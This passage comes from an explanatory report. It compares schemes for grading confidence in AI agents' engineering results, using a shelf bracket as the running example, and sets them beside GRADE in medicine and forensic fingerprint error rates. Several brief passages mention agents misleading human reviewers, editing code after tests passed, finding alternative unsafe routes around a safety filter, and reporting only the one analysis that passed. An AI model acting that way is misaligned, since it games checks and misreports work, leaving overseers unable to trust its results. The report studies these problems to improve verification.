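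Contradictory evidence causes a similar problem. The paper illustrates the danger of averaging with three items scored at 0.95, 0.90 and 0.30, the last being a blog post that contradicts published benchmarks. The mean is 0.72 and the minimum is 0.30, and the paper treats the minimum as a correct warning. But if the other two items are sound benchmarks, using the minimum gives all the evidence the score of one poor blog post.

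For future versions, Gilda and Gilda suggest choosing the rule to fit the structure of the evidence, with the product for independent evidence. Multiplying three scores of 0.8 gives 0.51, which is worse than having one study. The quantity to multiply is the chance of being wrong, as in *Soei* (2026), a design for tracking the work of teams of coding agents. If signal i has confidence cᵢ and reliability weight wᵢ, the combined confidence is

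1 − (1 − w₁c₁)(1 − w₂c₂)(1 − w₃c₃) …

With full weights, three signals at 0.8 combine to give 0.992. The formula's result can be too high. For example, three signals at 0.5 give 0.875, even though a signal that leaves an even-odds claim at 0.5 adds no information.

Tian and Narayanan (2026), in *From Formulation to Articulation*, avoid the arithmetic altogether. They write about information theory, where a proof often reduces a theorem to a finite calculation and a computer then does the calculation. They grade the two parts separately:

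- The argument gets A-0 if nobody has fully checked it, A-1 if the authors have, A-2 if an outside expert has, and A-3 if a proof assistant has.
- The calculation gets N-0 if the proof does not depend on one, N-1 for ordinary numerical evidence, N-2 for a rigorous certificate such as exact arithmetic, and N-3 if someone has independently reproduced the certificate or formally verified its link to the theorem.

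The overall assessment is then the grade of the "weakest indispensable link". If an exact calculation (N-2) is attached to an unchecked argument (A-0), the theorem remains provisional. The rough hand calculation cannot lower the grade, because the result does not depend on it and it is therefore not indispensable. This is probably the most practical rule for combining grades, because it keeps the separate grades visible and does not require anyone to decide whether a blog post is worth 0.70 or 0.60.

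Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, model how strongly a successful partial check supports a whole document. With a fixed checking budget, that support weakens as the number of claims grows. For example, suppose each claim in a report has an independent 2% chance of being wrong, and a reviewer checks five claims and finds no errors. If the report has ten claims, there is about a 90% chance that the other five are all correct. If it has fifty, the chance that the other 45 are all correct is about 40%. A label on a whole report should therefore also state how many of its claims reviewers checked.

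### Evidence that goes out of date

In the First Principles Framework, every piece of evidence has an expiry date. After that date, the evidence's score becomes 0.1, which stands for "we no longer know", and the team must repeat the test, record a reason for waiving it, or retire the decision. Negative findings expire too, so a claim that a test had lowered to 0.05 rises to 0.1.

Because a decision takes the lowest score among its premises, the Redis decision falls from 0.70 to 0.10 the day after any of its three premises expires. A benchmark that is one day out of date can therefore score lower than an untested suggestion, which can score up to 0.35. Teams would have good reason to set long expiry dates or waive the alerts. The expiry date works better as a reminder to recheck the evidence than as a measure of how much it has weakened.

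Gilda and Gilda tested the idea on two of their own internal projects, one with a single developer and one with two. They report that 14 of 62 recorded decisions (23%) had evidence that expired within two months. Developers had already run into 12 of these during incidents or while restructuring code, and the audit found the other two. Working out what had gone stale took 4.2 hours on average.

The projects had not used expiry dates, so Gilda and Gilda assigned them afterwards, using 60 days for the first project and 45 for the second. They count evidence as stale once its date has passed, whether or not the decision is still right. They acknowledge that longer periods would have produced fewer stale decisions from the same history, and that they had no record of when any decision had actually become wrong.

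Expired evidence can also still support the original decision. In one of the paper's examples, a team repeated an expired benchmark for a language model, got a 12% better result, and kept the model. The claim that automatic alerts would have caught all 14 stale decisions is true by definition, because the same date makes the evidence stale and triggers the alert.

The audited history starts in December 2025, less than 60 days before the paper's date of 28 January 2026. Any evidence in the first project that had outlived a 60-day window must therefore predate that history. The 12 cases that developers ran into are better evidence of a real problem, but they include routine restructuring as well as incidents.

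The paper cites Knight Capital as an example of what stale assumptions can cost. The trading firm lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012, when a software update activated code that had been dormant for nine years. Gilda and Gilda do not claim their framework would have prevented the loss. It could have helped only if someone had recorded the decision to keep the old code and set a date to review that decision.

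An expiry date is probably wrong for the bracket's label, because the steel will be just as strong in 60 days, but a designer could move a screw hole an hour after the analysis. *Soei* instead counts a task as verified only if a check passed after the last generated change and covered every file in the task. Under that rule, the 15 programs in Hamdi and colleagues' study that agents edited after testing would not have received the label. Expiry dates make more sense for evidence that can become outdated even when the files don't change, such as a traffic forecast.

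### The PROOF Ladder

*Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (Barnes, 2026) proposes PROOF, a scale for grading data analyses written by AI agents. The name stands for provenance, reproducibility, openness, oversight and falsifiability. Barnes, an astronomer, drew most heavily on SLSA, a set of levels for the integrity of software supply chains, and also on the certification of artworks.

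| Level | Name | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Self-consistent | Code and data are under version control, a person has verified the results, and tests ideally cover at least 95% of the code |
| 2 | Published | The researchers release the data and declare how they used and controlled AI |
| 3 | Reproducible | Others get instructions for repeating the analysis, ideally byte for byte, and the authors attest that they have done so |
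| 4 | Traceable | A public record covers every step from the raw data on, including the prompts to the agents and what the researchers did themselves |
| 5 | Regenerated | A researcher rebuilds the analysis with a different AI agent and gets results within tolerances published in advance |
| 6 | Attested | Independent parties publicly confirm that they have regenerated the results with several agents |

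The scale grades how well researchers monitored and controlled the AI's part in the work. Barnes states that it does not measure whether the results are accurate. Even at Level 6, the observations may be corrupt, the researchers may have misunderstood the problem, or several agents may have introduced the same bug.

Level 5 is a much better check than running the same program again, which would repeat its mistakes. But the second team uses the first publication as its plan. If that publication contains the misread load, the second analysis will start from it too, and the wrong stress could still reach Level 6. Because the rebuilt analysis relies on the first team's reading of the problem, it is not independently verified in the sense used here.

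Level 1 has a similar weakness. Test coverage measures how much of the code the tests run, but a test can run code without being able to detect a mistake in it. The displacement test with a tolerance larger than the displacement would count towards the 95%. Elsewhere in the paper, Barnes recommends "falsification tests", in which a developer deliberately breaks the code, for example by changing a "less than" sign to "greater than", and confirms that a test fails. If a developer changed the program to return a displacement of zero, the faulty test would still pass, which would reveal the fault. Level 1 does not require falsification tests, though they would improve it.

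The order of the levels suits open science better than engineering. Level 2 requires public release, so a company with confidential drawings would stay at Level 1 even if it could reproduce every analysis exactly and had a complete internal record. It could apply the requirements of Levels 3 and 4 internally but could not claim those levels.

Barnes also built software, coded entirely by AI agents, that keeps agents in a closed environment and monitors file changes. The software can confirm levels only up to Level 3, which one example project has reached. Barnes describes the levels as somewhat arbitrary and leaves open whether reaching Level 6 with AI takes less work than reaching Level 3 without it.

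### Tiers of checks

*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) ranks checks by whether passing shows that the claim is true and by how hard it is for an agent to pass without being right.

| Tier | Kind of check | How it might look for the bracket |
|---|---|---|
| I | Formal proof checker | A proof assistant accepts the derivation of the bending formula |
| II | Executable test | The solver reproduces a textbook case |
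| III | Physical measurement or simulator | A second solver agrees, or someone loads a real bracket |
| IV | Source citation | The allowable stress matches the cited clause of the design code |
| V | Learned verifier or proxy score | A trained model gives the report a high score |
| VI | Human expert judgment | An engineer reviews the mounting |
| VII | Agreement among agents, or logs | Three agents read the same load from the drawing |
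| VIII | The model's own judgment | The agent rates its own report as sound |

Engineering simulations fall in Tiers II and III. Ding and colleagues rank automatic tests above human experts because an agent can mislead a person more easily than it can fool a test. That reasoning holds when the test and the expert address the same question. For the bracket, they address different questions, and an engineer who looks at the wall can detect a wrong mounting assumption that the second solver cannot. Tier III also ranks the second solver equally with a load test on the real wall, even though the load test might expose the error.

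The paper partly deals with this by grading each claim separately. A chip-design agent might have Tier II evidence that a circuit works but only a model's opinion (Tier VIII) about the quality of the layout. Ding and colleagues warn that a strong check on one claim often makes a neighbouring claim seem more credible, even though nobody checked it.

They also recorded what the developers of 24 AI research systems disclose. Twenty release their code and 17 their prompts, but only nine release the random seeds or execution traces needed to repeat a run. Sixteen explain how the reported results were selected, and nine describe any check that a finding is new. Most of these systems would struggle to meet Barnes's Level 3. They did not test whether the released code runs.

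Nine of the systems use their results to choose the next step. Only one of the nine used an outside check to guide that choice. It was a materials-science platform from 2020, older than today's language-model agents, that used physical measurements to select its next experiment.

The counts for code and traces deserve more trust than those for novelty checks and selection. A second reader reclassified ten of the systems and agreed with the first in 90% of cases on what a system releases, 60% each on how it selects results and how it checks novelty, and 50% on how autonomous it is. Part of the disagreement may come from missing information, because the second reader saw only abstracts while the first had read the full papers.

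### Grading the agent

*AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) grades released versions of agents from 0 to 7 stripes. It rates 40 capabilities, such as stopping runs that would otherwise continue forever, and separately records how strong the evidence for each one is. A weighted average gives a provisional level, which minimum requirements can then limit. For example, an agent cannot get more than two stripes unless actual runs have demonstrated its safety behaviours. This is a sensible compromise between grading by the average score and grading by the lowest, because only weaknesses in essential capabilities can override the average.

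Language models judged 30 public agents from their code and documentation. Seventeen got one stripe, one got two, and the other 12 had no definite level because the material provided did not include the necessary files. When the models judged the same material again, 27 of the 30 levels stayed the same. When the selection of material changed, only 11 of 22 levels stayed the same. Whoever chooses the files can therefore greatly affect the level.

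A grade expires when the agent's version changes, or after twelve months unless an assessor renews it. It measures the agent's safeguards rather than its accuracy. A well-built agent can still misread a load, so its grade is little evidence that a result of 180 MPa is right, and it can't be used as the starting odds in a Bayes calculation.

### The bracket on six scales

Some of the confusion between these scales comes from the word "level". *Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026) reviewed 17 papers on checking language models, 11 of them only from their abstracts, and found five meanings of the word. A level can describe how finely a check divides the output, how abstract the concepts are, what action a verdict triggers, which part of the system the check covers, or where the standard of correctness comes from.

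Yin's own scale uses the last meaning. At L0, the model under test supplies the standard. At L1, the standard comes from a fixed rule based on the task's text, and at L2, from an independent source such as a measurement. L3 and L4 are for formal systems that can also prove nothing is missing, for one property at L3 and for a whole domain at L4. L5 would require such a proof for any property, which is impossible. A second language model's answer counts only as L0, because the two models may make the same mistakes. This is a safe rule for a label, though it is stricter than the evidence requires, since agreement between models is usually some evidence that an answer is correct.

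Gilda and Gilda use L2 to mean that a claim has passed an empirical test. Ding and colleagues have a separate scale for autonomy, where L2 means that an agent can complete one stage of research by itself. Readers can't tell what "L2" means on a drawing unless the drawing also names the scale.

Suppose two solvers agree on 180 MPa, and the files are in a company's private version-control system with good tests. Someone on the team has checked the plots and output files, but nobody has checked the load or the mounting. An engineer who took no part in the analysis then measures the mounting on site, confirms the load and finds no fault in the rest of the model. The table shows where the result falls on each scale before and after that visit. Some placements are by analogy because several of the scales were not designed for brackets.

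| Scale | What it grades | Two solvers agree; load and mounting unchecked | After the engineer's visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gilda and Gilda | Evidence for the decision | At most 0.35, because the mounting is still a conjecture | The next-weakest premise sets the score |
| Tian and Narayanan | Argument and calculation | A-0, N-1 | A-2, N-1 |
| Barnes | Control and reproducibility | Level 1 | Level 1 |
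| Ding and colleagues | Kind of check | Tier III for the stress, Tier VIII for the mounting | Tier III for both |
| Yin | Source of the standard | L1 or L2 for the stress, L0 for the load and mounting | L2 for the load and mounting |
| Naik and colleagues | The agent's engineering | No grade for the bracket | No grade for the bracket |

The engineer's visit probably does the most to show whether 180 MPa is right, but it doesn't change the PROOF level. If the company instead published its files with a statement on its use of AI and exact instructions for repeating the analysis, the bracket would rise to Level 3 on the PROOF Ladder, and its grades on the other scales would stay the same. Both sets of grades would be accurate. A buyer needs the visit to judge whether the bracket will hold, and a colleague who has to update the analysis next year needs the files.

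The scales can also rank the same two results in opposite orders. If an experienced engineer measures the wall and works out a bracket analysis by hand but never puts it under version control, the analysis gets A-1 on Tian and Narayanan's scale and no PROOF level. An agent's bracket analysis gets A-0 if a person has checked its plots and output files but not its full reasoning, yet it can reach PROOF Level 3 if the company publishes everything and confirms that it can reproduce the result. Any table for converting between the two scales would therefore be wrong for at least one of these analyses.

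Even the highest grades don't cover what Yin calls the completeness blind spot. A check can confirm every answer it is given without showing that the answers are complete. Two solvers and a site visit might establish that the stress at the bend is 180 MPa, even though the screws would pull out of the wall at half the load. To cover this gap, the label would have to list the failure modes that someone considered.

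Neither Gilda and Gilda nor Barnes tested whether results with higher grades are right more often, and Naik and colleagues say that their levels still need validation. For routine calculations, it would be fairly simple to grade a few hundred results with known answers and count the errors at each level. Until someone does this, a team can use the scales to record what people and tools have checked, but not to estimate the probability that a result is right.

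## The record of evidence grading in medicine

The scales for AI results are too new to have a track record, but GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), the system that most medical guideline bodies use, has a long one. The group behind it formed in 2000, partly because health organisations used so many grading systems that readers confused them. More than 120 organisations now endorse or use GRADE, according to the GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?*. In 2025 the *BMJ*, a medical journal, published a simplified version called Core GRADE. *Why Core GRADE is needed* (Guyatt, 2025) explains that 20 years of separate papers had left users with outdated, badly organised guidance.

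### From a question to a grade

Raters start with a question that names the patients, the treatment, the alternative and the outcome. For example, they might ask whether steroids, compared with no steroids, reduce deaths among people who catch pneumonia outside hospital. Raters grade each outcome separately, because a trial can count deaths reliably but have incomplete data on patients' quality of life. They grade all the studies of an outcome together, usually after a meta-analysis, which pools the results into one estimate.

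Raters then choose a threshold. *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) lets them ask either whether the treatment has any effect or whether the effect is large enough to matter. The second question requires a minimal important difference, the smallest change that patients would consider important. The grade is the raters' level of confidence that the true effect lies on one side of the threshold, or within a range such as "little to no effect".

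The starting level depends on the type of study. Randomised trials start at "high", because chance decides who gets the treatment. Other studies start at "low", because the treated patients may have been healthier or sicker than the untreated ones to begin with, and statistical adjustment may not remove the difference.

*Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a sensible exception. In a study of 97,000 people who had a colonoscopy, 0.85 per 1,000 suffered a perforated bowel. Hardly anyone suffers one in a given month without the procedure, so the study gives high-certainty evidence of the harm even without a comparison group.

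Five problems can each lower the rating, usually by one level but sometimes by two. The first and last examples in the table come from *Core GRADE 4*, and the middle three are simple illustrations.

| Reason to lower | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Flaws in the studies may have shifted the results | In 15 trials of ways to get small children to eat vegetables, the flawed trials carried 69% of the weight |
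| Inconsistency | The studies disagree and nobody can explain why | Some trials find fewer deaths and others find more |
| Indirectness | The studies address a different question | The patients are children, but the trials enrolled adults |
| Imprecision | The plausible effects fall on both sides of the threshold | A drug might save 20 lives per 1,000 or none |
| Publication bias | Someone has held back unfavourable results | Companies or researchers published 37 of 38 positive antidepressant trials, but left 22 of the 36 others unpublished |

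Raters can raise the rating of non-randomised studies for three reasons. The first is a large effect. Raters consider going up one level if a treatment at least halves or doubles a risk, and two levels if it changes the risk fivefold. Babies who slept on their fronts had about 4.5 times the odds of sudden infant death, which justifies going up one level. The second is a dose-response gradient, in which more of the treatment produces more of the effect. A gradient can mislead, as when heavier coffee drinkers had more pancreatic cancer but also smoked more, and smoking was the cause. The third is that every plausible bias would have hidden the effect rather than created it. The Working Group still lists all three, but Core GRADE keeps only the first two.

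The final level is high, moderate, low or very low, and each has standard wording. Reviewers write that a treatment "reduces" deaths if the level is high, "likely reduces" them if it is moderate, and "may reduce" them if it is low. If the level is very low, they write that they are very uncertain about the effect.

### One set of trials, two grades

For the pneumonia question, Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues use a meta-analysis that found 29 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients on steroids. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of plausible true effects, ran from 52 fewer deaths to 6 fewer. The rating starts at high because the studies were randomised trials. If the raters find no bias, inconsistency, indirectness or publication bias, imprecision is the only remaining possible reason to lower it.

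If the raters ask only whether steroids save any lives, the threshold is zero. The whole interval shows a benefit, so the rating stays high and the summary reads "steroids reduce deaths". If they consider 10 deaths per 1,000 the smallest important difference, the interval crosses the threshold, because the true figure might be only 6. The rating then falls to moderate, and the summary says steroids "likely" bring an important reduction. If the threshold is 5 deaths per 1,000, the rating stays high.

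These grades rest on the same evidence but differ in how many lives the raters judged to be an important number. A reader who sees "moderate" without that threshold doesn't know what the raters were moderately sure of.

A wider interval can lower the rating by two levels. In a comparison of lower and standard steroid doses for vasculitis, an inflammation of the blood vessels, the lower dose led to 21 fewer deaths per 1,000, but the interval ran from 60 fewer to 36 more. That range includes both an important benefit and an important harm, so the rating drops from high to low. Guyatt and colleagues also suggest that raters who are unsure whether to drop one level or two should ask whether "likely" or "may" is the better description. This advice is practical but a little circular, since readers will assume that the grade determined the wording.

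### Why the recommendation has its own grade

A guideline panel must also advise doctors, and GRADE rates that advice separately. *Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, Vandvik and colleagues, 2025) defines a recommendation as strong when the benefits clearly outweigh the harms, and as conditional otherwise. Older papers call conditional recommendations "weak".

The grade for certainty of evidence can differ from the grade for strength of recommendation. Suppose good trials leave no doubt that a blood thinner prevents strokes and also causes serious bleeding. Patients who fear a stroke more than a bleed should probably take it, but others could reasonably refuse. The recommendation should therefore be conditional even though the certainty is high, and a single combined grade could not show both.

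The evidence about the bracket's stress and the permission to use the bracket are separate in the same way.

The wording of a recommendation is meant to show its strength. The American Heart Association's *GRADE Terminology for Strength of Recommendation and Criteria for Evidence Certainty Assessment* uses "we recommend" for strong recommendations and "we suggest" for weak ones. Akl and colleagues (2012), in *"Might" or "Suggest"?*, ran a randomised comparison of such phrases with doctors and found none clearly better at conveying strength. A better verb alone is therefore unlikely to stop people misreading a label.

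### How far raters agree

In *The GRADE approach is reproducible in assessing the quality of evidence*, Mustafa, Santesso and colleagues (2013) had 25 people rate the evidence for 16 outcomes after two training exercises. Ten were students of research methods and 15 belonged to the GRADE Working Group. Each person first gave an overall impression and then applied GRADE.

With impressions alone, reliability for two raters was 0.31 among the students and 0.27 among the GRADE members, on a scale where 1 is perfect. With GRADE, it rose to 0.66 and 0.72. Everyone used GRADE second, so some of the gain may come from a second look at the material. Still, reliability more than doubled in both groups, and the students did nearly as well as the system's developers.

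Reliability rose further with three or four raters, to between 0.74 and 0.84. These figures almost exactly fit the standard formula for averaging several people's ratings. If Mustafa and colleagues calculated them that way, the reliability of a single rater would be only about 0.5. Reliability did not improve when pairs discussed their ratings and agreed on one.

Agreement was lower when people applied GRADE to their own messy reviews. In *From the Trenches* (2012), Hartling, Fernandes and colleagues had two experienced reviewers independently grade the evidence in each of three reviews, for a total of 111 assessments. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa does not work when one rater gives every item the same mark, so some entries show percentage agreement instead.

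| What they rated | Infant bronchiolitis | Torn shoulder tendons | Hip fracture pain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | 0.41 | 33% agreed | 0.06 |
| Consistency | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.79 |
| Directness | 41% agreed | 100% agreed | 100% agreed |
| Precision | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Overall grade | 0.44 | 58% agreed | 0.18 |

Raters agreed well on consistency in two of the reviews, probably because they could usually start from a standard statistic. They agreed poorly on precision in all three. Often there was no pooled estimate, and many outcomes had no accepted figure for the smallest important difference. *Interrater reliability of grading strength of evidence* (Berkman, Lohr and colleagues, 2013) similarly found that existing instructions seemed adequate for straightforward pooled trials, but that experienced reviewers could differ greatly when the evidence mixed study types, measured outcomes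 in different ways or appeared to show no effect.

The two sets of numbers are not directly comparable, because Mustafa and colleagues used a different statistic and trained their raters. But together they suggest that GRADE makes raters more consistent mainly where it gives them a rule to follow.

Core GRADE partly responds to this. Guyatt and colleagues acknowledge that users have struggled to decide between lowering a rating once and twice, and their flow chart requires raters to choose a threshold first. This should remove one cause of disagreement within a team, though two teams can still choose different thresholds. Teams can also judge bias differently. Guyatt and colleagues describe one review that classed a study as high-risk after a single flaw, another that required two flaws and a third that required three. They consider a cutoff of one or two flaws reasonable and a higher one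 questionable. The agreement studies all predate Core GRADE by more than a decade, so they can't show whether it has helped.

### Whether higher grades hold up better

People can agree on a grade that means very little. Gartlehner, Dobrescu and colleagues (2016), in *The predictive validity of quality of evidence grades*, tested whether estimates with higher grades are more likely to hold up when new evidence appears. They took conclusions graded as high by Cochrane, a network that publishes systematic reviews, as the best available answers. They prepared 160 documents with evidence of varying strength, had pairs of professional reviewers grade them, and checked whether each document's estimate matched Cochrane's.

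In a separate survey, 208 experts had said how often they expected estimates at each grade to remain stable. They expected at least 86% of high-grade estimates to do so. The full report, *Assessing the Predictive Validity of Strength of Evidence Grades* (Gartlehner, Dobrescu and Evans, 2015), found that 71% to 76% did, depending on the definition of "stable". For the lowest grade, the experts expected no more than 33% to remain stable, but 54% did by the strictest definition.

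The study also measured how well the grades separated stable estimates from unstable ones. When one of each was picked at random, the stable estimate had the higher grade 56% to 58% of the time, counting ties as half. That figure would be 100% if the grades were perfect and 50% if they were useless.

This is a poor result for GRADE, but parts of it rest on few cases. Only 17 of the 160 documents received a high grade, so the 71% to 76% that remained stable were 12 or 13 estimates, when the experts would have expected about 15. The result for the lowest grade rests on slightly more cases, with 13 of 24 estimates stable when at most eight were expected.

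The choice of topics probably also made weak evidence look better. The sample included only questions that eventually acquired strong evidence, so it left out weak early findings on questions that researchers later abandoned or that stayed controversial. The study also tested a variant of GRADE used by a US government programme, and it used a GRADE rating as its standard for the truth.

Gartlehner and colleagues attribute the result to a mismatch between how much people expect estimates to change and how much the estimates actually change. When they chose the most favourable figures within the experts' expected ranges, the grades fitted well under two of the three definitions of stability. But they chose those figures after seeing the results, and the choice does not improve the 56% to 58%.

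GRADE's definition of certainty has also changed. Under the older wording, used in *Non-pharmacological interventions for the improvement of post-stroke activities of daily living*, high quality meant that further research was very unlikely to change confidence in the estimate. The current definition concerns thresholds. If the pneumonia estimate moved from 29 to 15 fewer deaths, it might fail a test of stability, but it would still be above a threshold of 10. A fairer test of current GRADE would measure how often later evidence moves an estimate across the threshold.

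Djulbegovic and colleagues (2022) reported more favourable but still mixed results. High-certainty evidence changed less often than low-certainty evidence, but the size of the estimated effects did not differ systematically between the two. GRADE's levels seem to indicate reliability to some extent, though much less than their names suggest.

### Strong advice on weak evidence

Panels also use the separate grade for recommendations in ways GRADE's developers did not intend. *World Health Organization Recommendations Are Often Strong Based on Low Confidence in Effect Estimates* (Alexander et al., 2014) examined WHO guidelines from 2007 to 2012. Of 289 strong recommendations that used GRADE, 160 (55%) rested on low- or very-low-certainty evidence.

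Some of these were probably justified, because GRADE allows strong recommendations on weak evidence in special circumstances, such as when patients will probably die without treatment and the treatment might save them. But 55% is a high share for cases that are meant to be exceptions. *Core GRADE 7* restates the general rule that low or very low certainty should lead to a conditional recommendation.

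Panels are under some pressure to break that rule. *High quality of the evidence for medical and other health-related interventions* (2016) found that high-quality evidence was uncommon in Cochrane reviews, yet a WHO panel still has to give health ministries useful advice. An engineering manager who has to release a bracket by a delivery date is in a similar position. Separate grades don't stop either of them from acting on weak evidence, but they do leave a record of it, which is how Alexander and colleagues could count the medical cases.

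### A review of AI agents that used GRADE

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) applied GRADE to research on specifying, checking and enforcing safe behaviour in AI agents. The review covered 38 studies and gave seven of the field's nine main claims the lowest rating, very low. Each of those seven claims rested on one or two studies in narrow settings.

The review adapted GRADE because the standard tool for judging bias in medical trials did not suit a collection of software systems and surveys. It instead used four questions of its own: whether the tested safety properties match real risks, whether the controls and baselines are adequate, whether the tests go beyond toy settings, and whether the researchers disclose failures. It rated six studies at low risk of bias, 14 at moderate risk and 12 at high risk. Another six had no testable claim to rate.

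Grading each outcome separately is useful because one result can hide another. In a study of agents that carry out transactions, a safety filter blocked 94% of unsafe actions. But the agents found other unsafe routes, and in most settings they completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. A label that reported only the first outcome would be accurate but badly misleading. The second outcome also needs caution, because nobody had independently repeated the study.

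Dantas and colleagues take "very low" to mean that further studies will probably change the figures substantially. That is close to GRADE's older definition, but in Gartlehner's sample more than half of the estimates with the lowest grade stayed stable. AI results may well change faster than medical ones, since the models themselves change, but the grade alone doesn't show that they will. Seven of the nine claims are graded "very low", so the grade does little to separate them, and a description such as "one study, one type of task" is more informative.

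### What engineers can borrow

The most useful practice to copy is writing down a reason for each reduction in a rating. PRISMA, the reporting standard for systematic reviews, requires this, and the EQUATOR Network's *Certainty of evidence* calls for explanations that are concise and easy to understand. If a label reads "Moderate, because nobody has checked the mounting" instead of just "Moderate", the next engineer knows to check the mounting.

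Choosing the threshold first also works well in engineering. A ±15% band around the bracket's 180 MPa reaches 207 MPa, which is over the limit, so the rating for "below the limit" should fall. A ±10% band reaches only 198 MPa, which is still under the limit, so the rating can stay the same. This step is easier for engineers than for doctors because the design code usually supplies the threshold.

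GRADE handles flawed evidence better than a rule that always takes the lowest score. Guyatt and colleagues describe a review of the effect of steroids on hospital stays for pneumonia. Three sound trials found that steroids shortened the stay by one day, and six weaker trials found a reduction of 4.4 days. The reviewers used only the sound trials and did not lower the rating. Under Gilda and Gilda's minimum rule, the weak trials would have lowered the score of the whole body of evidence.

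The direction of an error also matters. In trials that added the drug primaquine to malaria treatment, doctors knew who was taking it, which should have led them to report more side effects in that group. They reported slightly fewer, so the flaw strengthened the evidence that the drug was safe, and the reviewers did not lower the rating. Similarly, a hand calculation that puts a shelf bracket's whole load at the tip overstates the stress. If the calculated stress is still below 200 MPa, the crude assumption is no reason to doubt that the actual stress is too.

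GRADE is much less suited to rating one new calculation. Meader (2014) notes that it applies most directly to a meta-analysis, though people can use it on single studies. A single bracket analysis gives no way to assess inconsistency between studies, and the distinction between randomised and other studies doesn't help with a stress calculation. An agent that runs five analyses and reports only the one that passed creates a rough equivalent of publication bias, but a reader can detect this only from a record of all five. It would also be hard to find two trained raters per outcome for 200 brackets a week.

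The approach is better suited to a claim about the agent's method, such as "this agent's bracket stresses are within 5% of measured values". Several test sets could support that claim, and raters could check whether the choice of brackets was biased, whether the test sets disagree, and whether there are too few cases to be sure of the error rate. If the developer releases a new version of the agent, the old tests become indirect evidence, and the rating should fall until someone repeats them. The office could grade each version once and attach to each bracket only the checks that bracket had passed.

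## The record of forensic reporting standards and court admission

GRADE rates a body of studies, but an engineer usually has to judge a single finding about one bracket. Forensic scientists also judge single findings when they compare a fingerprint, a bullet or a shoe mark with one from a suspect. For decades they often simply reported a "match", sometimes claiming complete certainty, and courts rarely asked how often such matches were wrong.

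The US National Research Council, which advises the government on science, found in *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States* (2009) that, among forensic methods, only DNA analysis had a rigorous record of linking evidence to a particular person with high certainty. It also criticised examiners' reports for using phrases such as "match" and "consistent with" without agreed meanings, although the choice of phrase can strongly affect a jury. The council called for standard terms and model reports.

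### Whether a method works, and whether it worked this time

The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) turned this criticism into two tests in *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016).

A method has *foundational validity* if the same examiner reaches the same answer twice, different examiners agree, and the answers are right, all at measured rates that suit the intended use. For methods that depend on human judgment, PCAST wanted "black-box" studies, in which many examiners judge samples whose true origin the researchers know. The researchers count the wrong answers without asking how the examiners reached them.

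*Validity as applied* means that the method worked in the case at hand. The examiner must be able to apply it reliably and must have done so. The samples in the studies must resemble the evidence in the case, and the examiner must report the error rates and claim no more than the studies support.

PCAST judged fingerprint comparison foundationally valid but found that it produces false matches more often than many jurors would expect. Firearms comparison did not meet the standard because it had only one suitable study, and bite-mark comparison fell far short of it. The Department of Justice declined to adopt PCAST's recommendations on which evidence courts should admit, so its two tests are influential but not legally binding.

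Both tests also apply to the bracket. If an agent's calculated stresses fall within 5% of measured values on 200 test brackets, its method works. But if it then reads the load as 500 N when the specification gives 800 N, it has misapplied the method, and its record on the test brackets doesn't make this result any more reliable.

### Counting wrong identifications

PCAST relied heavily on *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions*, in which Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2011) tested 169 fingerprint examiners. Each examiner compared about 100 pairs of prints from a pool of 744. Each pair consisted of a latent print (the partial mark a finger leaves on a surface) and a clean print from a known finger. For pairs from different fingers, the researchers searched an FBI database for similar prints, because those are the most likely to fool an examiner.

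The table covers the comparisons in which the examiner first judged the latent print good enough to support an identification. The last column is the rate for same-finger pairs divided by the rate for different-finger pairs, calculated from the counts.

| Examiner's decision | Same finger (5,969) | Different fingers (4,083) | Ratio of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | 3,663 (61%) | 6 (0.15%) | About 420 |
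| Inconclusive | 1,856 (31%) | 455 (11%) | 2.8 |
| Exclusion | 450 (7.5%) | 3,622 (89%) | 0.085 |

Five examiners made the six false identifications, while 85% of the examiners wrongly excluded at least one true match. The examiners were evidently much more careful to avoid false identifications than false exclusions, a difference that a single accuracy figure would not have shown.

The false-match rate also depends on how one counts "inconclusive" answers. PCAST left them out, which gives 6 errors in 3,628 decisions, or about 1 in 600. Allowing for chance, it said the true rate could be as high as 1 in 306. A study by the Miami-Dade police found 42 errors in 995 decisions, with an upper limit of 1 in 18, though many of those errors may have been clerical. PCAST wanted juries to hear both upper limits.

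The examiners in the 2011 study were volunteers who knew they were being tested, so errors could be more common in everyday casework. Hicklin and colleagues (2025) later ran a similar test with 156 examiners, reported in *Accuracy and reproducibility of latent print decisions on comparisons from searches of an automated fingerprint identification system*. They found false identifications in 0.2% of different-finger comparisons, and one examiner made most of them. An average error rate for the profession can therefore be far too high for most examiners and far too low for a few, which is why PCAST's second test concerns the individual examiner.

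An engineering office could copy this design. It would need results already known to be right or wrong, including wrong ones that look right. It would also have to let the checker answer "inconclusive" and count those answers separately.

### From an error rate to a likelihood ratio

The ratio in the last column is a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable a finding is under two competing explanations:

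LR = P(finding, if the claim is true) ÷ P(finding, if the alternative is true)

Examiners declared an identification in 61% of same-finger pairs and 0.15% of different-finger pairs, so an identification is about 420 times as probable when the prints come from the same finger as when they don't. This figure is a likelihood ratio, as is the 4.75 by which a passed check multiplied the odds in the earlier bracket example.

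The odds that the suspect left the print depend on the odds before the comparison as well as on the likelihood ratio, so a ratio of 420 does not by itself mean odds of 420 to 1. If the other evidence gives the suspect a 50% chance of being the source, an identification raises the probability to 99.8%. If the suspect comes from a database search and has a 1% chance of being the source, an identification raises it to about 81%, and nearly one such identification in five would be wrong. The figure of 420 is also an average, and the ratio should be higher for a clear print and lower for a smudged one.

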